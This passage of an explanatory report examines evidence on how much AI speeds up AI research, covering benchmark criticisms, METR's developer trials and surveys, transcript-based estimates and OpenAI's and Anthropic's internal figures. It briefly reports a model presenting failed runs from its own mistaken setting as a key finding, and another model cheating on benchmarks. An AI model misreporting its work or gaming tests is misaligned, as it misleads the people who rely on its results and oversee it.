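That doesn't mean AI could do 65% of the job, because the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the ones that take an employee most of the time. For instance, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run. According to Hong and colleagues, a manager would have rejected each of these pieces of work or sent it back for changes.

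One mistake is especially relevant to AI research. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. An attentive researcher would have raised the limit and started again, but GPT-6 Astra reported the failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A simple automatic check might well have passed the experiment, because nothing had crashed. Similar errors occur when agents write whole research papers.

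None of the models in Hong's November test, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard for employees either. The standard is demanding because a model must do the task alone, and a draft that only saves an employee time doesn't meet it. But some tasks are within reach. Hong and colleagues removed the task of making a basic chart from the October test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. Epoch AI has now partly automated that step in its daily work.

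### What rising scores still show

Some researchers accept most of these criticisms but still think benchmarks are informative. A benchmark could exaggerate how useful every model is and still show correctly that each generation is more useful than the last, just as a bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high still shows whether someone is gaining weight.

METR's study of maintainers gives this some support. The maintainers accepted more work from the later models than from the earliest one, and the later models' work also passed the automatic tests more often. The maintainers' acceptance rate may have risen about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the test pass rate, but METR called the evidence for this weak. Most of the difference disappeared when METR looked only at models that were the best when released.

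Kwa defends time horizons in a similar way. They grew from about a second for GPT-2 to several hours for the models of early 2026, so an error of a factor of two in one measurement hardly affects the trend. If METR had measured every time horizon at double its true length, the doubling time would be exactly the same. But Kwa trusts the long-run trend of one doubling every six or seven months much more than the figure for any single model.

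This defence works only if the error stays roughly constant. Suppose the measured time horizon rises from one hour to four in a year, which is two doublings. If the first figure is right but the second is twice the true value, the true horizon has doubled only once, and progress was half as fast as it looked. The error may be growing, because companies have more and more gradable tasks to train on, and GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than earlier models. Kwa also reports a concern from Tom Cunningham, a METR colleague, that nobody has timed people on most of the longer tasks. If METR has misjudged how long those tasks take, it may also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

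Benchmarks are also bad at ranking models of the same generation. In *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7*, the software engineer Dan Luu looked at two popular ones. On a quick reading, DeepSWE put OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.5, level with Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5, while Senior SWE-Bench put Anthropic's previous model ahead of OpenAI's newer one. Luu notes that neither result is a plausible summary of how good the models are. Only one of DeepSWE's 113 tasks vaguely resembled anything Luu had done in the past year, so the overall score was no help in choosing a model for that work.

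Large and lasting gains are harder to dismiss. A model that fixes 90% of the bugs in a benchmark is almost certainly a more useful programmer than one that fixed 2%, even if some of the answers leaked. But the scores don't measure how large the benefit is. An agent whose time horizon doubles may need help half as often, but Kwa expects the remaining failures to be more complicated, so each would take a person longer to sort out. Some jobs are also not worth handing over until the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, and METR has far too few tasks to measure success rates that high. To estimate the research speed-up from a time horizon, Kwa wants to know how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking the output and doing the rest themselves. Measuring this requires recordings of people at work.

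## Do AI tools make experienced programmers and researchers faster?

METR made recordings of this kind in the spring of 2025, during a randomised trial with experienced programmers. The programmers worked more slowly with AI than without it. The models they used are now very old, so the slowdown is poor evidence about today's tools. The more lasting finding is that the programmers believed AI had made them faster, which gave researchers good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

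### The 2025 trial

Most earlier studies had found that AI speeds up programming, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, saw weaknesses in how those studies measured the effect. Some used artificial exercises, including one that found a 56% speed-up at writing a very basic web server, a kind of program that AI models had probably seen many times in training. Others counted lines of code or finished changes, which AI can increase without anyone getting more done, for example by writing ten lines where a person would write five.

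Becker and colleagues recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks for their project, such as fixing a reported fault, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI for each task. Because the developers listed the tasks before the flip, AI could not change what counted as a task.

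On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. They mostly worked in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and reported their own times.

Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The raw averages differed by 34%, but random assignment had put slightly harder tasks in the AI group, and the 19% figure is adjusted for this using the developers' predictions.

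Almost everyone had expected the opposite. The table also shows each figure as uplift, which is the time without AI divided by the time with it.

| | Change in time with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 39% less | 1.6x |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 38% less | 1.6x |
| Forecast by the developers | 24% less | 1.3x |
| The developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less | 1.25x |
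| Measured | 19% more | 0.84x |

The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer, with a correlation of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times. But they were wrong about how AI would affect those times, and several months of using it barely changed their minds.

### Why the developers were slower

The screen recordings show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and reading them. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took 9% of their time and waiting took 4%. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code.

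Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five:

- The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have kept using it where it didn't help.
- They knew their projects extremely well, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best.
- The projects were large and complicated.
- The AI was unreliable.
- It lacked knowledge that nobody had written down, such as why a piece of code looks the way it does.

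The evidence was mixed or missing for ten other causes and went against the remaining six. The researchers call this analysis speculative, because splitting 246 tasks into smaller groups leaves few in each.

Critics objected that the developers had too little practice. Nearly all had used a language model before, but only 44% had used Cursor. People often slow down when they first adopt a tool and speed up once they have learned it, so a short trial might measure only the initial slowdown.

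The trial can't rule this out. The developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, but those with more than 50 hours seemed to work faster with AI. In a talk, *Long Tasks and Experienced Open Source Dev Productivity*, Becker (2025) explained that this last result depends heavily on how one developer is classified. The developer had logged 140 hours in time-tracking software but cautiously reported 50, and so was placed in the less experienced group. Moving them would bring the more experienced group's speed-up close to zero. An audience member pointed out that people already in that group might have been just as cautious in reporting their hours. Becker accepted this but doubted that lack of practice explained the whole gap between expected and actual results. He had watched many of the recordings, and the developers' prompts were generally reasonable and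 sometimes better than his own.

Others objected that hardly anyone works under such conditions. Someone who has known a project for five years may see the solution before starting, which leaves AI little to add. Becker and colleagues agree that their result is compatible with large speed-ups on new projects or unfamiliar code. But Becker suggested that the software AI companies use to run finished models for customers may be more like the mature open-source projects in the trial than like the scripts researchers write for a single experiment.

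### A second trial that developers avoided

METR started another trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including coding agents such as Claude Code. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones contributed over 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in a post, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, but warned readers not to rely on them.

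The returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, a speedup of about 1.2x. The new developers took 4% less. AI may have made no difference to either group, since the confidence intervals ran from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

The main problem, more than chance, was that the trial was missing some of the developers who expected AI to help them most, because many no longer wanted to do half their work without it, even when METR paid them. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged others.

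Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part said they had left out tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

Holding back a few tasks can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take four hours by hand. AI cuts the time for seven of them by 10% and the other three to one hour each, saving about 30% of the time overall. If the developer submits only the seven, the measured saving will be 10%.

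Running agents in parallel also made task times hard to measure, because a developer may start a second task while an agent works on the first. If a developer works on three tasks at once, finishes them all in three hours, and reports three hours for each, AI will look three times slower than it was.

METR concluded that its estimates were probably too low. Its summary for supporters, *Progress Report* (2026), says the new data suggest that recent models materially speed up developers. That conclusion is reasonable, especially since interviews with the participants also suggested a speedup, but METR describes the data as only very weak evidence of how large the speedup is.

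The study's design is hard to fix. METR could assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or none, which would stop developers from withholding individual tasks from the study. But even fewer AI enthusiasts would then agree to join, because they might have to work without AI entirely. As the tools improve, METR would also have to pay developers more to work without them.

### Estimating the saving from transcripts

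Researchers can avoid this problem by letting people work as they like and estimating afterwards how long the same work would have taken without AI. In a note for METR (2026), Amy Deng tried this on 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of METR's technical staff in January 2026.

To estimate the time each person spent, Deng divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted those in which the person typed at least one message. A window counted only once, even if the person was directing several agents. An AI model read a shortened version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced software engineer would have needed for the parts that succeeded. If someone was active in twelve windows (two hours) and the model estimated eight hours, the time saving was 4x.

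The seven people's savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x. Deng thinks their real uplift was substantially lower, for several reasons:

- **Extra work.** People use AI for tasks they would otherwise skip. Deng looked at eight finished changes by one colleague, who would not have made three and a half of them without AI. These accounted for about 47% of the estimated time.
- **Work without AI.** Transcripts leave out everything people do by themselves. Someone who codes for four hours with a saving of 4x and then spends four hours in meetings has done 20 hours' worth of work in eight, which is 2.5x.
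- **Specialists.** Staff mostly do what they are good at, so they would have needed less time than the average experienced engineer.
- **Generous estimates.** When Deng compared 34 of the model's estimates with people's own, the model's were usually longer. It tended to count a task as successful if the user left without complaining.

The method can also undercount human time. If someone spends twenty minutes reading an agent's code without typing, that time may not be recorded, which makes the time saved look larger.

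Deng calls the figures a "soft" upper bound because a person could gain even more from AI outside Claude Code, though she thinks this is unlikely for these seven people. The person with the 13x saving averaged more than two main agents running at once, while the others rarely averaged more than 1.5. Running several agents might be a better way to work, or it might be a fast way to get through unimportant tasks.

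Epoch AI has since applied a similar method to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor finished changes that would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. Nobody could do that much by hand in a day, so AI did increase output on those days, but this doesn't show how much of the extra work mattered.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses a much larger dataset, covering more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. By the time developers had autonomous agents, AI had raised the number of code changes they saved by 180%, but its effect on how much they released was much smaller.

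### Faster work and more valuable work

METR distinguishes three kinds of uplift from AI: on the tasks a person would have done anyway, on the tasks the person does now, and in the value of the work. These can differ widely. For example, a researcher might spend 36 hours in a week on experiments, which AI doesn't speed up, and four hours using AI to make a website that would have taken 120 hours by hand. The week's work would have taken 156 hours without AI, so the uplift on present tasks is 3.9x, but the uplift on the original tasks is 1x. If the website is merely nice to have, the uplift in value is probably also close to 1x.

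The value of work matters most for AI progress, but it is difficult to observe. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked about it in a survey of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. It asked how long they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as the previous month's. It also asked how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

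When METR asked how much AI increased the value of their work, respondents' median answer was between 1.4x and 2x, depending on the question. When it asked about speed, the median was 3x. This gap would be expected if people were using AI to do more low-value work, though METR was surprised that it wasn't larger. Looking back, the typical respondent put their uplift in value at 1.3x in March 2025, and they expected 2.5x by March 2027.

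Developers in the first trial, which took place around March 2025, felt faster by about as much as the respondents reported for that month, but AI was actually slowing them down. If people still overestimate by the same proportion, a felt uplift of 2x is really about 1.3x. But the respondents did different work from the developers in the trial, and there is no way to know whether the error has stayed the same.

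METR examined the seven people who reported an uplift of 10x or more on at least two questions. It could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. A third seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR suspected that the quantity of work had increased more than its value.

METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the 2025 trial, or they may have overcorrected for it. METR thinks the first explanation is more likely but can't test it. The sample is also far from random, since about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have had unusual views about AI.

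Staff surveys at AI companies, which often ask about speed, have the same problems. METR recommends asking about value, and surveying managers or productivity researchers rather than the people who do the work. That would help when employees mistake enjoying AI for getting more done, but managers can be wrong too.

### Two models on the same task

In November 2026, METR tried an experiment that didn't require anyone to give up AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned each participant one of two Claude models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. All participants had eight hours of active working time for the same task, which was to make a fine-tuning script run faster. This is real AI R&D work, since fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further.

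With Fable 5, participants needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that participants with Opus 4.6 reached in eight hours, a speed-up of 1.8x. Using a fixed task avoids several of the earlier problems, because participants can't hold back the tasks that suit AI best or spend the time saved on unneeded work. The result also doesn't depend on how fast participants felt they were working.

However, the 1.8x is Fable 5's uplift over Opus 4.6, rather than over working without AI. The uplift over working without AI is 1.8 times the uplift from Opus 4.6 on the same task, which the experiment didn't measure. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast, Fable 5 made them 2.7 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 slowed them down as much as the tools in the 2025 trial did, Fable 5 still made them about 1.5 times as fast. A slowdown that large is unlikely with a model from 2026, but the experiment can't rule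 it out.

The task also suits AI unusually well, because timing the script immediately shows whether a change has helped. The study was a pilot, and METR published it as an unpolished note with less review than its main research. It is the most direct evidence here that a better model can make people faster at AI research, but its estimate of the size of the gain is not very reliable.

A study of everyday programming suggests otherwise. In June 2026, an American export-control order cut off access to Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks, and many developers went back to an older model, mostly Opus 4.8. Yining Hua of Harvard used this as a natural experiment. According to *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated summary from Pipeline Mag, the switch barely changed how much of the developers' work was merged (accepted into the main version of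 the software), and adopting a coding agent had made far more difference than the choice of model.

Both results can be right. Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6, so the developers lost less than the gap METR measured. In a company, changes also have to wait for a colleague's review, and a better model doesn't give that colleague more time. Developers may also have saved their hardest tasks for Fable 5's return, which might not show up in a count of merged changes.

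### When handing over a task saves time

None of these studies measured how long people spent on each step of working with an agent, but a simple calculation shows which steps matter. Say a task takes a person *T* hours by hand, and an agent succeeds at it with probability *q*. Instructing the agent and checking its work take the person *c* hours, whether or not it succeeds. If it fails, the person does the whole task by hand. On average, handing over the task costs

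*c* + (1 − *q*)*T* hours.

This is less than *T* only if *c* is less than *qT*. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks its staff gave them. For a three-hour task, *c* would then have to be less than 0.46 × 3 = 1.38 hours, or about 1 hour 23 minutes.

| Instructing and checking | Average total time | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1 h 52 min | 1.6x |
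| 45 minutes | 2 h 22 min | 1.3x |
| 1 h 23 min | 3 h | 1x |
| 2 hours | 3 h 37 min | 0.83x |

Even if instructing and checking took no time, the uplift would be only 1.85x, because the person would still have to do 54% of the tasks. So an agent this unreliable can't make anyone many times faster at a fixed list of tasks. The person can spend longer on instructing and checking if failed attempts are partly usable. If a failure still saves half the work, they can spend up to 2 hours 11 minutes without losing time.

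The calculation leaves out the agent's running time. That is correct if the person has other work to do while the agent runs, which is easier with several agents running at once. But someone who spends 45 minutes per task on instructing and checking, and then redoes the failures, will finish about 3.4 tasks in an eight-hour day however many agents are running, compared with 2.7 without AI.

Parallel agents help much more when nobody has to redo the failures. A researcher with a long list of equally promising ideas can drop the ones the agent fails to carry out and move on to the next. The limit on *c* stays the same, but the uplift becomes *qT*/*c*. With 45 minutes of instructing and checking, the uplift rises from 1.3x to 1.8x, and with 15 minutes it rises from 1.6x to 5.5x. But agents tend to fail at the same kind of task, so the researcher may drop the most original ideas.

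The researcher could also set two agents to work on the same task. If their failures were independent, at least one would succeed 71% of the time. Their failures usually won't be independent, since both agents may lack the same unwritten fact. The researcher also has two attempts to check.

So far, the person has noticed every failure. Suppose instead that they miss one failure in ten, or about 5% of all tasks, and that each missed failure later wastes 20 hours, as colleagues build on a false result and then have to find the mistake and redo the work. The limit on time spent instructing and checking falls from 1 hour 23 minutes to 28 minutes. It would be worth spending up to 55 more minutes per task on a check that caught every failure, but this would use up much of the time the agent had saved.

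## What do OpenAI's and Anthropic's own records show?

AI companies can study how AI affects research much more closely than outsiders can. METR had to recruit developers and pay them to do half their work without AI. OpenAI and Anthropic already have transcripts of their researchers' sessions with agents, along with the code, experiments and computing bills. Both companies published figures from these records in 2026. The figures leave little doubt that agents do a large and growing amount of work inside the companies, but are much weaker evidence of how much agents speed up the research.

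### Agent workdays at OpenAI

OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" on September 6, but its definition includes no minimum success rate, so an agent that finished only one task in five might still qualify. The figures on how researchers use agents are more informative.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour, a figure that Fortune (2026) found striking. An agent-workday is eight hours of agent running time, so the figure does not mean that every researcher had the equivalent of three extra colleagues. If an agent takes half an hour to write a script that would have taken a person all day, it adds only a sixteenth of a workday to the total. An agent that spends eight hours on a bug and fixes nothing adds a whole workday. If OpenAI switched to a model that did the same work twice as fast, the figure would fall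 by half.

*OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that the agents' total running time was less than the humans' working time before June, but averaged 5.7 workdays per researcher by the autumn. More than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at the peak of a typical day. Such heavy use suggests that the agents are at least sometimes useful, but it is poor evidence that they speed up work, because the developers in METR's 2025 trial kept using AI while it slowed them down.

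OpenAI's researchers were also running more experiments, and in August the number per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown a great deal, and researchers with more chips would run more experiments even without AI. Comparing teams that got more chips with teams that didn't would help separate the effect of AI from the effect of the chips.

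The drop in requests for technical help is more persuasive. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments wouldn't run. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Researchers also posted less in one of the main internal channels for asking other teams for help, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where they took those questions instead. People have little reason to exaggerate this kind of decline, and researchers who got bad answers from agents would presumably have gone back to their colleagues. The drop is good evidence that agents have sped up one part of the work, repairing the research infrastructure.

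OpenAI sorted the agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research tasks. In January the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, especially technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the total. This fits OpenAI's statement that people set the priorities, but planning would look small in any case because OpenAI measured output in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model produces. A decision to drop a project takes one sentence, while the project's code may take thousands of lines.

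Agents also often needed help with longer tasks. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The number of interventions doesn't show how much of the researcher's time they took. One might take ten seconds, to answer a question about which dataset to use, or an hour, to read through the agent's work and find where it went wrong.

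### How often the agents succeed alone

On November 18, OpenAI published an update. Apart from a series of scores on a capability index, which concerns the pace of AI progress, most of it is about how researchers use agents and how well the agents do. This time the company estimated how often agents finish a task with no human intervention at all. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results:

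| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These percentages come from an AI system's judgement of what happened, because there were too many sessions for people to read. According to the September report, OpenAI used an agent to classify the sessions and estimated how long each task would have taken a person. It counted only the tasks whose outcome the agent could determine. OpenAI changed the method somewhat for November, so the two reports' success rates are not directly comparable.

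Leaving out uncertain cases can noticeably change the reported success rate. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks, of which 40 clearly succeed, 47 clearly fail and 13 leave no clear trace. The reported success rate is 40 out of 87, or 46%. If all 13 unclear tasks failed, the true rate is 40%, and if they all succeeded, it is 53%. Failures may be harder to trace, because a researcher who gets a useless analysis can close the window and redo it by hand.

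A bigger problem with the trend is that researchers choose which tasks to delegate. If agents always completed 70% of tidy tasks and 10% of messy ones, the overall success rate would still rise from 23% to 46% if tidy tasks grew from 22% of delegated tasks in March to 60% in October. Researchers learn what agents are good at, so some of this shift has probably happened. OpenAI cautions that the figures may partly reflect a change in what researchers delegate.

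The bias could also go the other way and hide some of the improvement, because researchers may give agents harder work as they come to trust them. In September, OpenAI noted that its researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks than before. Grouping tasks by length corrects for some of this, but some three-hour tasks are messier than others. Several stronger models came out between March and October, so it would be very surprising if the agents had not improved at all. OpenAI could measure how much they improved by giving an old model and a new one the same sample of tasks.

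Success also depends on the kind of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded alone at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models for users. Becker had suggested that this serving software resembles the mature open-source projects in METR's trial, where AI was least helpful, and OpenAI's 25% figure is consistent with that. If a person must redo a three-hour task whenever the agent fails, delegating it saves time on average only if instructing the agent and checking its work take less than 2 hours 22 minutes at a 79% success rate, or less than 45 minutes at 25%.

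These tasks are very short compared with the time horizons measured on some benchmarks. If agents succeed alone at 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, their time horizon on OpenAI's own work is probably two or three hours. METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from June, was 11.3 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) made the comparison at an 80% success rate and found a far larger gap. The time horizons expected from the models' benchmark scores were 33 times longer than those in OpenAI's data and 41 times longer than those in similar data from Google. The gap at OpenAI grew between June and October.

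Part of this gap comes from comparing different things. Naam used time horizons that forecasters had extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, since METR's tasks are too easy to measure the newest models well. OpenAI's researchers may also step in because an agent is slow or because they have a better idea, so some tasks don't count as unaided even though the agent would have finished them. But these differences would have to be enormous to explain a factor of 33. The comparison supports Kwa's warning that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. It also suggests that forecasts are much too optimistic if they assume agents can complete real research projects as long as their benchmark horizons.

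### What researchers spend and what they think

OpenAI's researchers use agents at a cost that few other employers would accept. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth a day. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI gave several reasons for the recent growth, including a switch to more expensive models, so the increase doesn't show that researchers handed over four times as much work. Researchers also don't pay for the agents themselves, and people who can use agents for free will use them for tasks that are barely worth doing.

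OpenAI asked 101 researchers what they would give up to keep the agents. The median respondent would give up 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, for three months of access to the best agents. If the alternative were having no AI at all, six people with agents would be worth as much as ten without, an uplift of about 1.7x for the team. That is much lower than many people's estimates of their own speedup. People may answer more carefully when asked about a trade, because they have to consider everything their colleagues do. But the answers are still self-reports, and the trade was hypothetical.

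In interviews in the same report, however, researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", meaning sloppy work that an AI system produces in bulk. According to The Rundown AI, the researchers told OpenAI that people had come up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that the interviews covered. But for GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

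This is an exception to the rest of OpenAI's data, in which agents mostly build, run and repair things that people have decided on. One good idea about pretraining can matter more than thousands of routine tasks, and it would hardly show up in a count of tokens or workdays. But "helped to produce" could mean that the agent had the idea or that it ran the calculation that gave a person the idea, and interviews after the fact are a poor way to tell which.

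### Anthropic's code and surveys

Public benchmarks can't measure how much AI speeds up AI development, so Anthropic published evidence from its own work to supplement them in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). In the second quarter of 2026, contributors to its code merged on average eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Claude wrote more than 80% of the production code that Anthropic merged (AI Brief, 2026) and, in May, succeeded at 76% of the company's most open-ended engineering tasks.

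Anthropic's 76% can't be meaningfully compared with OpenAI's 46%, because the two companies used different tasks and graded them differently. Anthropic also cautioned that the eightfold figure overstates productivity because it is based on lines of code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of the new code had become the constraint. Anthropic calls this an example of Amdahl's law, under which the steps that haven't been sped up limit how much faster the whole process can get.

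Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, gives a broader measure. It uses Epoch AI's automation scale, on which grade 4 means that AI completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. By August, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in this sense, up from less than 1% in February. Claude did large parts of the task in at least 90% of the work, and did none of the work fully autonomously.

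Claude, rather than Anthropic's staff, assigned these grades. The company collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, messages and documents from July, and sorted them into a tree with 378 categories at the finest level, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate copy of Claude chose the grade. If Claude overestimated its own contribution, the result would be too high. This matters less for the growth since February, provided the overestimate stayed the same. But the boundary between "large parts" and "most" of a task is rather vague, so a modest improvement across many categories could move a lot of work across it at once.

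Anthropic has also asked its staff directly, and it publishes some of the answers in its system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, heavy users reported a median uplift of 2x, with a mean above 3x because a few people gave very high numbers. For Mythos Preview, from April 2026, The State of AI reports a poll of 130 research staff in which the median respondent estimated that their output with the model was about 4x what it would be without AI. The rise from 2x to 4x suggests that staff found the newer model more useful, but it is weaker evidence that either number is right, since people in METR's trial misjudged even the direction of the effect.

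For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also asked 18 people whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher. Four gave it a 50% chance of being able to do so after three months of work on its scaffold. That is 22%, but even if the 18 were a random sample, the share of all staff who hold this view could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 48%. The question is also hard to answer because respondents have to imagine a scaffold that nobody has built.

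In May, METR criticised a similar survey that Anthropic had used in its February 2026 risk report. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because too few people answered, the answer options were too coarse and the wording may have influenced the replies. A larger sample would fix only the first problem.

In April, Anthropic concluded from its data in the Mythos Preview system card that AI's effect on its overall pace of progress was well short of a lasting doubling, and that the speedup was mostly in engineering execution and much less in research judgement. This is consistent with staff feeling four times as productive, because the pace of progress also depends on compute.

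### What eight times the code implies

Thomas Kwa argued that more could be inferred from the volume of code than Anthropic had concluded, in a note METR published on July 8, 2026, titled *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*. The note estimates productivity from what people produced, rather than by asking them how productive they feel.

Kwa divides a researcher's work into code and everything else, such as thinking, planning and reading results. His simplest model makes four assumptions:

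- A line of code is worth as much as it was before AI.
- Before AI, researchers spent half their time on code.
- AI speeds up nothing except code.
- Researchers divide their time so as to get the most research done.

Economists often describe a product that needs two ingredients with a Cobb-Douglas function, in which the output is the product of the ingredients, each raised to a power. Here that gives

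research = code^*a* × everything else^(1 − *a*)

where *a* is the share of time that researchers spent on code before AI, in this case one half. Code has gone up by a factor of 8 and everything else has stayed the same. Research has therefore gone up by 8^½, the square root of 8, which is about 2.8. So a researcher's uplift is 2.8x.

This formula assumes a particular relationship between the two ingredients, and nobody knows if it is right. Code and thinking might be more like left and right shoes, so that extra code is nearly useless without extra thinking. Or they might replace each other fairly well, as when a researcher runs a quick test of ten ideas and saves the trouble of working out which is best. Kwa therefore used a more general model with a number σ (sigma), which is low for shoes and high for things that replace each other. If AI makes coding *s* times faster per hour, the uplift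 *U* and the volume of code follow these equations:

*U* = (½ *s*^(σ − 1) + ½)^(1/(σ − 1))

8 = *s*^σ × *U*^(1 − σ)

For any value of σ, the two equations together determine *s* and *U*. (At σ = 1 they turn into the simple model.) Some examples show why the answer barely moves:

| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Time now spent on code | Researcher's uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.7x |
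| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.8x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.9x |

When σ is low, researchers soon have all the code they can use and turn to other work. If they still produce eight times as much code in a third of the time, AI must have made coding extremely fast, and the researchers gain many hours for everything else. When σ is high, they spend much more of their time on code because it has become the most efficient way to make progress, so a much smaller speed-up is enough to explain the extra code. The two effects roughly cancel, so the uplift is nearly the same in both cases. They cancel almost exactly when the volume of code has risen by a factor of e² (about 7.4), which explains the paper's title.

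In the model, if code and thinking were needed in fixed proportion, like left and right shoes, researchers could at most have doubled their code, because they already spent half their time on thinking and could at most double that. An eightfold increase in code would therefore rule out a fixed proportion.

The mathematics is sound, so the argument depends on its assumptions. The weakest is the one about the value of a line of code. In METR's 2025 trial, developers who did tasks both with and without AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use it. Kwa takes 1.83 as a rough middle value. Dividing 8 by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much useful code, which lowers the uplift to 2.1x. With the upper value of 2.6, the uplift falls to about 1.8x.

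Some of the code may also do things that weren't much needed. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush, who worked on the trial, pointed out that if AI writes 1.5 times as many lines for the same job and half the resulting code has very little value, the real increase is only about 2.7x and the uplift is 1.6x. Many lines may also belong to products such as Claude Code, which bring in customers but don't directly advance research.

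Kwa's best reply to the point about long-winded code is that the growth came in steps. Code per contributor was 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, and Kwa doesn't think the later models are much wordier, so wordiness is unlikely to explain most of the later growth. Some of the growth could still be low-value code, a problem that probably gets worse as code becomes easier to produce.

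The share of time spent on code matters just as much. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the middle of the answers people gave him, and he says a more thorough analysis should vary it. If researchers used to spend a third of their time on code, the simple model gives 8^⅓, or 2x, before any correction for wordiness. If they spent a quarter, it gives 1.7x.

The assumption that people divide their time well is harder to test. Kwa infers what code is worth from the researchers' behaviour, on the assumption that they wouldn't produce eight times as much unless it helped. But they might do it because programming with an agent is fun, or because colleagues and managers can see how much code they merge. Kwa's equations could therefore all be correct even if the researchers are wasting their time.

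Several errors could also mean that the true uplift is higher than estimated. AI certainly helps with some work besides code, and the model doesn't count that. Kwa's own central estimate is about 2.5x, and he thinks an uplift below 2x would need very large distortions. That is a little too confident, since Rush's example shows that moderate errors in two of the assumptions could bring it below that. Still, the argument makes it hard to believe that Anthropic's researchers get almost nothing from AI, because even a twofold increase in useful code would give an uplift of 1.4x.

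Kwa's result concerns individual researchers and would imply a smaller speedup for the company as a whole. He cites a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, in which the speed of R&D depends on labour to the power of 0.55 and on compute for the rest. If compute stayed the same, an uplift of 2.8x would make Anthropic's R&D 1.8 times as fast, and doubling its speed would take an uplift of 3.5x.

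### Who can check the figures

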